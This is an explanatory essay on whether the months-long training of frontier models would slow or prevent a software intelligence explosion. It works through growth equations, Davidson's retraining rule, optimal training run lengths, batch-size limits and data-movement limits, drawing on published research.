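# Retraining time in models of a software intelligence explosion

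## Why training time matters to a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence, in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Software here means everything about an AI system except the hardware: the design of the network, the data and methods for training it, and the programs that people build around the finished model. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion more broadly often ask how fast AI could design and manufacture better chips. A software intelligence explosion doesn't require new chips, so it could in principle go much faster.

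The scenario begins at full automation of AI R&D, when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, call such systems ASARA. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends largely on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Training time is another obstacle, because a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes months to train and can't start doing AI research until its training finishes.

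### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a network starts with random weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) and learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This takes months in big data centres and produces a base model, which can continue a document fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training covers every later change to the weights. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of the behaviour they want and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to good ones.

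Eth and Davidson wrote that pretraining mainly builds a model's abilities, while post-training, a much shorter stage, steers and sharpens them. They said post-training was already becoming longer and more central. OpenAI's published scores for its base models suggest how far that shift went. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets them as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI changed how its models divide up text in the meantime, which may distort the comparison, so the small difference is only suggestive.

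How soon an improvement helps depends on which stage of development it changes. A better prompt works the same afternoon, but a better pretraining method produces a better model only after a new training run is complete. In September 2026, the AI company Magic claimed in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its pretraining recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models, whose weights anyone can download. Even if Magic's measurements hold up, the recipe doesn't improve DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models in the comparison, because that model's weights were already trained with the old recipe. Small test runs immediately need less compute, which helps research, but if the researchers are themselves AI systems, the new recipe doesn't immediately make them more capable.

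### The feedback loop and its growth equation

Today people do most of the research that improves AI software. After full automation, AI systems do it. Better software then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which find further improvements. Diminishing returns counteract this feedback, since researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these forces compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If instead each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months, the third a little over one, and infinitely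 many doublings would fit into eight months. Real software would hit physical limits long before that. Because each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, the next doubling arrives sooner than the last if it needs less than twice as much research.

The literature usually writes this as an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of ideas in general. In the notation of Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, it reads:

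dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

S is the level of AI software, scaled so that doubling S helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. dS/dt is how fast S rises, R is the research input at that moment, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. At λ = 0.6, doubling the input makes progress only about 50% faster, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

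Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, a R^λ S^(−β). If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes a constant times S^(λ−β). This rate increases as software improves only if λ > β. Equivalently, r must be greater than 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software R&D, or the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of measuring this ratio.

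Research requires chips for experiments as well as thought, so Davidson and Houlden split R into cognitive labour, which grows with S, and computation for experiments, which stays constant. They give labour a weight of α (alpha), and the returns become r = λα/β. Their central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which make r equal to 1.2. With those values, each doubling of software takes about 97 percent as long as the one before, so progress accelerates gradually.

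The value of r is uncertain. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1 but rest on much thinner data. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration after full automation at about 60 percent. A lower weight on labour would reverse that conclusion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about two thirds of progress to computation, which cuts the effective returns roughly threefold and leaves them below 1.

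*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also questions whether one number is enough. It separates the returns to making AI cheaper to run from the returns to making it more capable, and in its model an explosion occurs only if both exceed 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the evidence as inconclusive but considers an explosion plausible enough to prepare for. If r is below 1, progress slows down with or without retraining, and the length of a training run affects only the details. The dispute over training time is about the case where r is above 1 and progress would otherwise keep accelerating.

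### The objection from training time

In the equation, and in the toy model, every discovery improves the AI workforce the moment someone makes it. The objection denies this. Laid out in steps, it goes:

1. To get a substantially better AI researcher, a developer must train a new model.
2. Training a frontier model takes months, and will go on taking months.
3. The feedback loop therefore turns only as often as a training run finishes.
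4. Each generation of AI can produce a successor only so much better than itself.

Progress therefore has a speed limit that no amount of research talent can raise. If training runs take exactly three months each and happen one after another, only four fit into a year. Suppose that before full automation a new model needs nine months of research and then three months of training, and that AI then speeds up the research but not the training.

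| Speed of research | Research (months) | Training (months) | Whole cycle (months) | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 | 3 | 3.09 | 3.9 |
| Instantaneous | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first tenfold speed-up triples the number of generations per year, but the next adds less than one generation per year. A three-month training run similarly slows Eth and Davidson's runaway case. If each doubling has to wait for a run, the first two doublings take 5 and 4.5 months, or 9.5 months in total. The original version goes to infinity in eight months.

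The table assumes that research stops while a model trains. In practice, a developer can look for the next improvement during the current run, but this does not raise the ceiling, because runs that use the whole cluster must still happen one at a time.

How much the ceiling matters depends on step 4, which is easy to overlook. Four generations a year could mean slow or very fast progress, depending on whether each is twice or a hundred times as good as the last. The growth equation doesn't limit how much one generation can improve on the previous one. If the AI workforce improves only once every three months and the equation is otherwise unchanged, then with r above 1, each generation multiplies software by a larger factor than the previous one did, because the bigger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems. Progress would still accelerate, in jumps. A fixed run length does rule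 out singular growth, in which the curve rises to infinity at a finite date, because an endless series of three-month waits can't fit before any date. But to show that progress stays slow, the objector also needs a cap on what one generation can achieve. Eth and Davidson include such a cap in their statement of the problem, but only as an "if", and they don't estimate its size.

### How long frontier runs take

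Three months is a realistic length for a training run in the recent past. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), put a frontier run at about three months and the gap between frontier model releases at one to two years, so most of the cycle was not training. Part of the remaining time goes to experiments. Epoch AI's study of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai counts the final training run as only one portion of the computation a company uses for R&D.

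Published run lengths fit Davidson's number. Epoch AI's table of training times lists 95 days for GPT-4 (2023), 100 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023), 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (2024) and 90 for xAI's Grok 3 (2025). By the table's estimates, Grok 3 used about seventeen times as much computation as GPT-4, in slightly less time. The extra computation came from running more and faster chips in parallel, so training runs can use more computation without taking longer.

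Training runs have lengthened over a longer period and across a wider set of models. Epoch AI's analysis of the longest training runs covers 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time, and finds that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, runs would reach about nine months around May 2027, with a wide margin of error (August 2025 to September 2029). At the same rate, a run in October 2026 would last roughly seven months. The four models above show no such lengthening between 2023 and early 2025, which is a reason to doubt the extrapolation.

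The table of training times ends in July 2025, and no developer seems to have published the length of a frontier run since then. A fair guess for pretraining in 2026 is three to seven months. The growth of reinforcement learning may have added to total training time, and a long post-training stage would delay the loop just as a long pretraining stage does.

In Epoch AI's analysis, training runs longer than about nine months don't make sense because the developer would do better to wait and start with improved methods. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now with today's methods or start later with better ones. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Under those assumptions, the most productive training length is one year divided by the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 8.6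 months.

The same formula counts against step 2 of the objection. If software improved ten times as fast while the chips stayed the same, the longest sensible run would shrink to about a month. Three months is therefore a choice suited to the present pace of progress, and developers in a software intelligence explosion would have strong reasons to choose shorter runs. The formula does not establish whether they could train a worthwhile model in a month.

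### Two replies

Eth and Davidson answer the objection in two ways. One answer accepts that each generation needs a new training run but holds that "training new systems could become quicker than it is now", because better algorithms reduce the computation a run requires. A developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the run and the rest to make the model more capable. Their argument requires only that each run be "somewhat faster than the last".

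In their other reply, they challenge step 1. Progress might continue through "methods other than lengthy training processes", such as better prompting, better scaffolds (the programs that give a model tools, memory and a procedure) and short rounds of fine-tuning. They also mention "modifying parts of already existing systems in novel ways". On this view, the base model can stay in place for a long time while the AI built on it keeps getting better at research.

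They tentatively conclude that the need to retrain "would likely delay an SIE [software intelligence explosion] rather than prevent it". They concede that every way of avoiding long training runs might fail or be exhausted, and that keeping r above 1 might use up the efficiency gains that would otherwise shorten the runs.

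## Spending efficiency gains on shorter training runs

Even if every generation of AI needs its own training run, the feedback loop can keep speeding up as long as the runs get shorter. An identity shows how that could happen on a fixed set of chips:

effective training compute = chip speed × duration × training efficiency

Chip speed here means the total computation that all the chips in the run perform per day. Training efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so doubling efficiency halves the computation needed for an equally good model. More effective training compute generally produces a more capable model.

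Suppose AI researchers double a developer's training efficiency while its chips stay the same. The developer can train for as long as before with twice the effective compute and get a stronger model, or train for half as long and get an equally capable one. It can also do some of each, in which case the factor by which effective compute grows times the factor by which training time shrinks equals two.

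So far, developers have mostly preferred to use efficiency gains to make models more capable. Eth and Davidson contrast GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did about the same things as GPT-3.5 faster and more cheaply, with GPT-4, which did more. They observe that developers get much more excited about releases like GPT-4. Anyone who replies that developers will use efficiency gains to shorten training runs is therefore predicting a change in behaviour.

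### Splitting a thirty-fold gain

Eth and Davidson give an example in which a training run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. The developer uses a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model stronger. The chips perform only a third as much computation in 20 days as in 60, but training uses that computation 30 times as efficiently, so effective training compute rises tenfold.

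If researchers find another thirty-fold gain before each later run and the developer always splits it the same way, the runs quickly become very short:

| Run | Length (days) | Total training time so far (days) | Effective training compute (first run = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 89.6 | 10,000 |

The total training time never exceeds 90 days, however many runs are added to the table. Each run takes a third as long as the one before, so the times form a geometric series, 60 + 20 + 6.7 + ..., whose sum is 60 / (1 − 1/3) = 90.

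Eth and Davidson give a general formula in a note to their report. If each run takes k times as long as the last, with k below 1, the total time for all runs is 1/(1 − k) times the length of the first. If the first run takes two months, the total is 8 months for k = 0.75 and 20 months for k = 0.9. So even a 10 percent cut per generation keeps the total finite, if the cuts can continue forever. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead expects training time to reach a minimum, which would end any singular growth.

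These totals cover training alone, and the research between runs may take longer. A thirty-fold gain is about 4.9 doublings. Eth and Davidson estimate that training efficiency currently doubles about every six months, so this gain would take almost two and a half years. They guess that software will double every month or two just after full automation, which would cut the time to between five and ten months. In their example, research would still take up most of the first cycle, which includes a two-month training run.

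Research times must therefore shrink along with training times. Eth and Davidson state this as two conditions that must both hold, r above 1 and k below 1. The conditions are in some tension, because an efficiency gain used to shorten a training run does not make the AI researchers better.

### Davidson's rule

In a Forethought note, Davidson estimates how much this tension reduces acceleration. The estimate uses N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. A low N means rapid acceleration. Davidson puts N at very roughly 5 if training takes no time, and thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

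Under the growth equation, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα−β), where λα is the effect of more AI labour and β is the effect of diminishing returns. The growth rate therefore doubles after N = 1/(λα − β) doublings of software. Davidson and Houlden's central values give an N of 20, a much slower acceleration than Davidson's 5. Both figures are very uncertain because N depends on the small difference between λα and β, which are both poorly known.

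Retraining adds a second step to the loop. Researchers improve the software, and the developer then trains a new model with it. To double the pace of the whole loop, both steps must take half as long.

1. After N software doublings, research goes twice as fast, so the research step takes half as long.
2. Training still takes as long as before, because the developer spent those N doublings on making the AI more capable.
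3. One more doubling of training efficiency halves the computation for an equally capable model. On the same chips, training then takes half as long.
4. The whole loop now takes half as long, after N + 1 doublings.

At Davidson's central estimate, N rises from 5 to 6. In a very aggressive scenario it rises from 1 to 2.

The rule also suggests how to split a gain so that training and research speed up at the same rate. At N = 5, one doubling in six goes to shortening the run. A thirty-fold gain would then shorten a 60-day run to 34 days, a factor of about 1.8, and increase its effective compute 17-fold. Eth and Davidson's threefold cut uses almost a third of the doublings for speed, which is more than training would need to keep pace with research at N = 5. At N = 1, half the doublings go to speed, so the same thirty-fold gain would make the run about 5.5 times faster and increase its effective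 compute by the same factor.

### How much longer the explosion takes

A geometric series converts the change in N into time. If the pace of progress doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. At N = 5 this ratio is 87 percent, so if the first doubling takes one month, the second takes 0.87 months, the third 0.76, and so on. In the mathematical model, infinitely many doublings take a total of 1/(1 − 0.87), or 7.7 months. At N = 6 the ratio is 89 percent and the total is 9.2 months.

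The table below gives the totals as multiples of the first doubling time, which is the same with and without retraining. The totals are calculated from Davidson's rule and do not appear in his note, but the row for N = 5 agrees with his summary that acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

| N without retraining | Total time | N with retraining | Total time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 71% |
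| 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 10 | 14.9 | 11 | 16.4 | 10% |
| 20 | 29.4 | 21 | 30.8 | 5% |

Retraining adds roughly the same amount of time in every row, about 1.4 first doubling times. This barely changes a scenario that would have lasted 29 first doubling times, but greatly lengthens one that would have lasted only two. The most aggressive scenarios therefore slow down the most in relative terms. They rely on very quick compounding, but up to half of their doublings have to go toward shortening training runs to keep pace.

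Eth and Davidson's toy model of AI researchers who write papers falls between these cases. Each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the last, so N is about 2.4. Davidson's rule raises N to 3.4. If the first doubling still takes two months, the series then ends after about eleven months instead of eight.

The percentages don't depend on progress going to infinity. At N = 5, making the AI workforce a thousand times as productive takes ten doublings. Without retraining, these take 5.8 times as long as the first doubling. With retraining, researchers must find twelve doublings, because two go to shortening training runs, and the total time rises to 6.9 times that first doubling, again a 19 percent increase.

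The assumption that the first doubling time is the same in both cases affects the result. It is fair if training runs are already short by the time AI fully automates AI R&D. Davidson expects this if automation comes gradually, because research would speed up over several years and developers would shorten their runs along the way. If full automation comes suddenly, while training still takes months, the first improved model arrives late and delays everything that depends on it. Davidson's simulations start from that situation and show longer delays.

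### Research and training on the same chips

Davidson assumes that research and training happen one after the other, though he acknowledges that they overlap in practice. The rule might therefore overstate the delay.

Overlapping research with training helps less after full automation, because AI researchers run on the same chips that would train their successor, while human researchers can think without using the company's chips. Suppose research for the next model would take two months on the whole cluster and training would take one. Doing one after the other takes three months. If the developer instead runs both at once, with two thirds of the chips for research and one third for training, each takes three months, so a new model still arrives every three months.

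Doing research and training in parallel has some benefit because a smaller group of researchers duplicates less work. If λ is 0.6, two thirds of the research input produces progress at 78 percent of the full rate, so three months of it yields about 18 percent more progress than two months at full strength. But what the researchers find during a run generally comes too late for the model in training. Davidson's assumption of separate steps is therefore a better approximation for automated research than for AI companies today.

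### Whether half the computation means half the time

The last step of the rule holds only if every chip stays as busy in the shorter run as in the longer one. Training is a long sequence of small updates to the weights, and each update starts from the result of the one before. If a better method needs half as many updates, the run takes half as long. If it needs the same number of updates but half the computation in each, the chips may still spend as long exchanging results, in which case the run shortens by less than half.

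Davidson's conclusion assumes that developers can split training across enough chips at once. He says that retraining could slow an explosion "much more" if they can't. Physical limits on how far training can be split set a minimum run length, however efficient the training method becomes.

### The cost of a doubling spent on speed

The N + 1 rule counts each halving of training time as the loss of one software doubling, which is probably too low. One reason is that doubling effective training compute makes a model more capable, which could help research more than a software doubling, the equivalent of a second copy of the old model. Eth and Davidson consider new capabilities much more important than pure efficiency gains. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth two software doublings when used to train a stronger model, using it to shorten training instead gives up both, and the rule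 becomes N + 2.

The other reason is that researchers still have to find the efficiency doubling that is used to shorten training runs. Finding it uses up one of the easier remaining improvements, so the next is harder to find, and the AI researchers looking for it are no better than before. The growth equation can be used to calculate how much this slows progress.

Let f be the number of software doublings that researchers have found, and s the number that went into making the AI more capable. Write p for λα, the effect of AI labour on research. The research pace then changes by a factor of 2^(ps − βf), because better AI speeds up research and every discovery makes further discoveries harder. For the pace to double, ps − βf must equal 1. Halving the training time takes one doubling, so s = f − 1. Substituting gives:

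f = (1 + p) / (p − β) = N(1 + p)

This equals N + 1 if improvements never get harder to find (β = 0) and is larger otherwise. For N = 5, it ranges from 6, when β is zero, to 10, when p is 1 and doubling AI labour doubles the speed of research. At p = 0.3, Davidson and Houlden's central value, it is 6.5, and the explosion takes 28 percent longer instead of 19 percent. At p = 1, the explosion takes nearly twice as long. With all of Davidson and Houlden's central values, N rises from 20 to 26, and the explosion takes 29 percent longer instead of 5 percent.

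The size of the delay is thus less certain than the table suggests, and the table gives the low end of the range. But the formula also supports the more important half of Davidson's conclusion, that if progress would accelerate without retraining, it still accelerates with retraining, but more slowly. This is because N(1 + p) is finite and positive whenever p is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

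Because p and β are constants in the equation, keeping r above 1 never uses up the gains needed for shorter runs, which Eth and Davidson fear could happen. In reality, r should fall as software approaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. Every doubling of efficiency used to shorten training brings software closer to that limit without making the AI more capable. An explosion with retraining might therefore start to slow down at a lower level of ability than one without it, as well as taking longer to reach that level.

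### Why developers would choose shorter runs

Developers could shorten their training runs, and faster progress would give them a reason to. Under Epoch AI's formula, the longest sensible run gets shorter as progress speeds up.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived that formula before the debate about retraining began. If a developer can't change chips or methods during a run, and they improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years that ends on a fixed date achieves effective compute in proportion to

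L × e^(−gL)

If a training run lasts L years and must end on a fixed date, its effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), where g is the rate of technological improvement. The first factor is the time available, and the second is the penalty for starting L years earlier with less advanced technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g, so doubling the rate of improvement halves the best run length.

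If only chips improved, at 2022 rates, the best training run would last about 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms reduces this to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets, which give developers another reason to wait, reduces it to 6.5 months. In an extension from May 2026, developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, so they gain less by waiting for a bigger budget and the best length rises to 10.2 months.

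Sevilla and colleagues called the pace of algorithmic progress their biggest uncertainty. They had estimated it from image recognition, where training became 44 times as efficient in seven years. Epoch AI's later figure of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months) is lower than the earlier 1.2 years mainly because it uses a faster estimate of algorithmic progress, ranging from twofold to sixfold a year.

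Sevilla and colleagues argue that competition has a similar effect to a fixed deadline, which real developers often lack. Many companies start runs at different times, and the one that releases the largest model in any given quarter will be the one whose run length was closest to optimal. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* also says that runs rarely exceed six months because no company wants to release a model that is already outdated.

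In a software intelligence explosion only software improves, so chips and budgets no longer provide a reason to wait. The best run length is then about 1.44 times the software doubling time, and a developer who insists on three-month runs pays an increasing penalty. These figures are arithmetic from the formula:

| Software doubling time | Best run length | Effective compute of a three-month run, compared with the best |
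|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.7 months | 67% |
| 2 months | 2.9 months | nearly 100% |
| 1 month | 1.4 months | 71% |
| Half a month | 22 days | 18% |
| A quarter of a month | 11 days | 0.6% |

Three-month runs are almost ideal when software doubles every two months, the slower end of Eth and Davidson's guess for the period just after full automation. When software doubles every month, a three-month run still loses fairly little effective compute relative to the best length. When it doubles every week or so, a developer who starts a three-month run gets less than a hundredth of the effective compute that an 11-day run would deliver by the same date. The pressure to shorten runs is therefore weak at the start of an explosion and becomes overwhelming later. The best run length halves each time the pace of software progress doubles, as Davidson's rule requires.

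The formula probably understates the incentive to shorten runs. It counts only how good the model is on a given date, but a model that finishes training early can start improving its successor early. It also ignores the value of the chips before the run starts, when they could be running AI researchers. Some existing reasons for short runs would remain too. Sevilla and colleagues mention hardware failures and software bugs, which can force a developer to discard a half-finished run, and uncertainty about future progress, which makes long commitments risky.

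A training run becomes obsolete only through improvements that the developer has to build in at the start. Better scaffolds and further fine-tuning can improve a model whose pretraining began months ago. If much of the progress comes from these methods, an older base model keeps more of its value, and its developer has less incentive to shorten the next training run.

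## What it takes to turn an efficiency gain into a shorter run

How much time an efficiency gain saves depends on which part of a training run it changes. In each step of a run, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to change the weights to predict that text better, and update them. Because the steps happen one after another, the length of a run follows a simple formula:

duration = number of steps × time per step

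The number of steps is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the batch size. The time per step is the computation for one batch divided by the chips' actual speed, which is always below their rated speed.

In practice, batch size affects the length of a run, because chips work inefficiently when each has too little to do and because very large batches waste data. Without these effects, doubling the batch size would leave the length unchanged, since the run would have half as many steps but each would involve twice as much computation.

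### Which gains shorten a run directly

A method that lets a model learn as much from half the tokens shortens a run directly, because at the same batch size the run needs only half as many steps.

Better use of the chips also shortens a run directly by making each step faster, but this gain is limited. If a run uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity for useful arithmetic, better code can make it at most 2.5 times as fast.

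Turning a reduction in computation per token into a shorter run is less straightforward. A developer can reduce the computation with a smaller network or with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. If each token needs half the computation, half the cluster could finish the run in the original time. To finish in half the time, the developer must find useful work for the other half of the cluster. It can divide each step more finely among the chips, or use larger batches and take fewer steps.

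### The limit on batch size

Larger batches help because each training step estimates the best update from a sample of the training data, and a larger sample makes that estimate less noisy. Doubling a small batch makes each step almost twice as useful because most of the estimate is noise, but once the batch is huge, the estimate is already accurate and more data adds almost nothing.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula for the cost of training a model to a given level of performance:

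(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps, and E is the number of training examples that the model processes. Smin is the fewest steps needed to reach the target with unlimited data per step, and Emin is the fewest examples needed with unlimited steps. The critical batch size is Emin/Smin. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

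Suppose that Smin is 100,000 steps and Emin is 100 billion tokens, which makes the critical batch size one million tokens. A run at that batch size takes 60 days. The developer then adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that each step takes the same time:

| Batch size (tokens) | Chips (first row = 1) | Steps | Tokens processed | Duration (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 200,000 | 200 billion | 60 |
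| 2 million | 2 | 150,000 | 300 billion | 45 |
| 4 million | 4 | 125,000 | 500 billion | 37.5 |
| 10 million | 10 | 110,000 | 1,100 billion | 33 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100,000 | Unlimited | 30 |

If a developer can use extra chips only for larger batches, the run never takes less than half its original time, however many chips the developer adds. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, but a tenfold cut in computation per token has the same effect as having ten times as many chips. Under the same restriction, that cut shortens the run by 45 percent instead of 90 percent.

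A developer that starts well below the critical batch size can shorten the run more by increasing the batch size. In the same example, a batch of 250,000 tokens needs 500,000 steps, so quadrupling the batch size makes the run 2.5 times as fast.

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images for a simple image model to at least 10 million observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. Harder tasks allow larger batches, and the critical size typically grows at least tenfold during a run. Frontier models might therefore have a lot of room for larger batches, but we can't tell how much from the 2018 experiments.

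### How the limit grows with scale

Later experiments put the limit for language models higher than the early method implied. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained models with one and seven billion parameters (weights) at several batch sizes to see where performance began to suffer. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. The standard 2018 shortcut of estimating this size from the noise in the updates gave values several orders of magnitude too low. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the limit rose, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps.

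The limit depends mostly on how much data a run uses. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, defined the critical size as the point where a run needs 20 percent more steps than perfect scaling would predict. In models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, it barely changed with model size when the amount of data stayed the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted law as

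critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. Twice as much data raises the limit by 39 percent.

This law also reduces the gain from using fewer tokens. Halving the number of tokens lowers the critical batch size by 28 percent, so a run already at that batch size needs 31 percent fewer steps instead of 50 percent. However, the law describes runs of different lengths that use the same training method, and a method that improves the model more per token might not follow it.

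Two papers from 2026 question the 2018 formula. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, tested it with a now common schedule that keeps the learning rate, which scales each update, constant for most of the run. Under the formula, a larger batch always needs more data to reach the same performance. In their experiments this was true early on, but later the larger batches needed less data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that the formula makes a batch of one example the most efficient choice, while in practice the best batch size grows with the amount of data, D. In his own fit it grows as D^0.57, and earlier fits he compares range from D^0.38 to D^0.69.

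Training with large batches therefore takes less compute than the 2018 formula implies, which makes it easier to shorten runs. But both replacement formulas still imply a minimum number of steps. Zhou and colleagues include this minimum explicitly, and in Schaipp's formula, too few steps leave an error that no batch size can remove.

### Delays within a step

The other way to use freed chips is to split each training step into smaller pieces. Chips can divide up the batch, the large matrices inside each layer, the layers themselves, or the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each of these splits requires the chips to exchange more data, which takes time.

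*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models these costs for chips of that time. It assumes a network of 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications, and a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication that adding chips cannot remove. A step passes through the network forwards and backwards, so it takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. At the time, a single multiplication in a large run typically took 1 to 10 milliseconds, so actual steps were far slower than this minimum.

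They found two thresholds for a three-month run. Above about 2 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, data movement leaves chips idle for a significant part of the time. Above about 2 × 10^31, the run can't finish in three months with any number of chips. In their formulas, both thresholds are proportional to the square of the run's length, so a run a tenth as long can be only a hundredth as large. Applying that rule gives:

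| Run length | Largest run with chips well used (operations) | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 1 month | 2 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^30 |
| 9 days | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^29 |
| 1 day | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^27 |

A fixed cluster also performs less computation in a shorter run, but only in proportion to the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the largest run of 2024 used about 10^26 operations and that this figure grows 4.2 times a year. On that trend, a three-month run in late 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27. In nine days, the same cluster performs about 2 × 10^26 operations, the most that the table allows for a run of that length with chips well used. A developer with this cluster could therefore shorten its runs from three months to nine days before idle chips became a serious problem. Runs could get shorter still, but each efficiency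 gain would then reduce their length less than proportionally.

The nine-day figure is very uncertain, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their closed-form estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude, and any error in them changes the shortest efficient run by the same factor. Three-month runs are already at the limit if their threshold is ten times too high, and the limit is about a day if it is ten times too low.

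Newer work on batch sizes supports the shorter figure. The model assumes batches of four million tokens, and its thresholds rise with the square of that number. Using the batch size of 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured would raise them about 18-fold. Under the model's assumptions, a run of 2 × 10^27 operations uses about 80 trillion tokens. The law from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size near 80 million for that much data, which would bring the shortest efficient run below a day, but that estimate extrapolates from experiments with a tiny fraction of the data. Faster connections between chips would also raise the threshold, by about 20-fold in one simulation by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph that linked all the chips as fast as neighbouring ones.

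Cutting a run from months to weeks therefore looks feasible with known methods of dividing the work. Cutting it from days to hours might need different training algorithms, such as ones that tolerate larger batches or use networks with fewer layers. These estimates cover pretraining. Reinforcement learning has a further delay because the model must generate each attempt one token at a time before it can learn from it.

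### Measured gains on fixed hardware

The clearest record of shrinking training time comes from the modded-nanogpt speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024. Contestants use eight chips to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as they can. The baseline, from May 2024, took 45 minutes. By January 2025, the record was under three minutes, so training time had halved about every two months. Contestants have lowered the record further since.

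Over those months, the number of training tokens fell from 10 billion to about 0.73 billion, nearly the same proportional drop as in training time. So most of the speed-up was direct, coming from fewer steps of roughly the same length. The contest fixes the hardware and the quality of the result, so it measures the same gain a developer would need to shorten a run.

The contest is weak evidence about the pace of such gains at the frontier. The model has about 124 million parameters, and training it on eight chips raises few of the problems of dividing work across a huge cluster. Contestants also started from a plain copy of GPT-2, a 2019 model, so they could begin by adding already published improvements, many of which frontier developers have used for years.

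In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released autoresearch, a program in which an AI agent edits training code, runs a short experiment and keeps the changes that help. He ran it for about two days on a small model he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time to train a larger model to GPT-2's level by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The result shows that an AI agent can find gains that carry over to a somewhat larger network, though that network still trains in about two hours on one machine.

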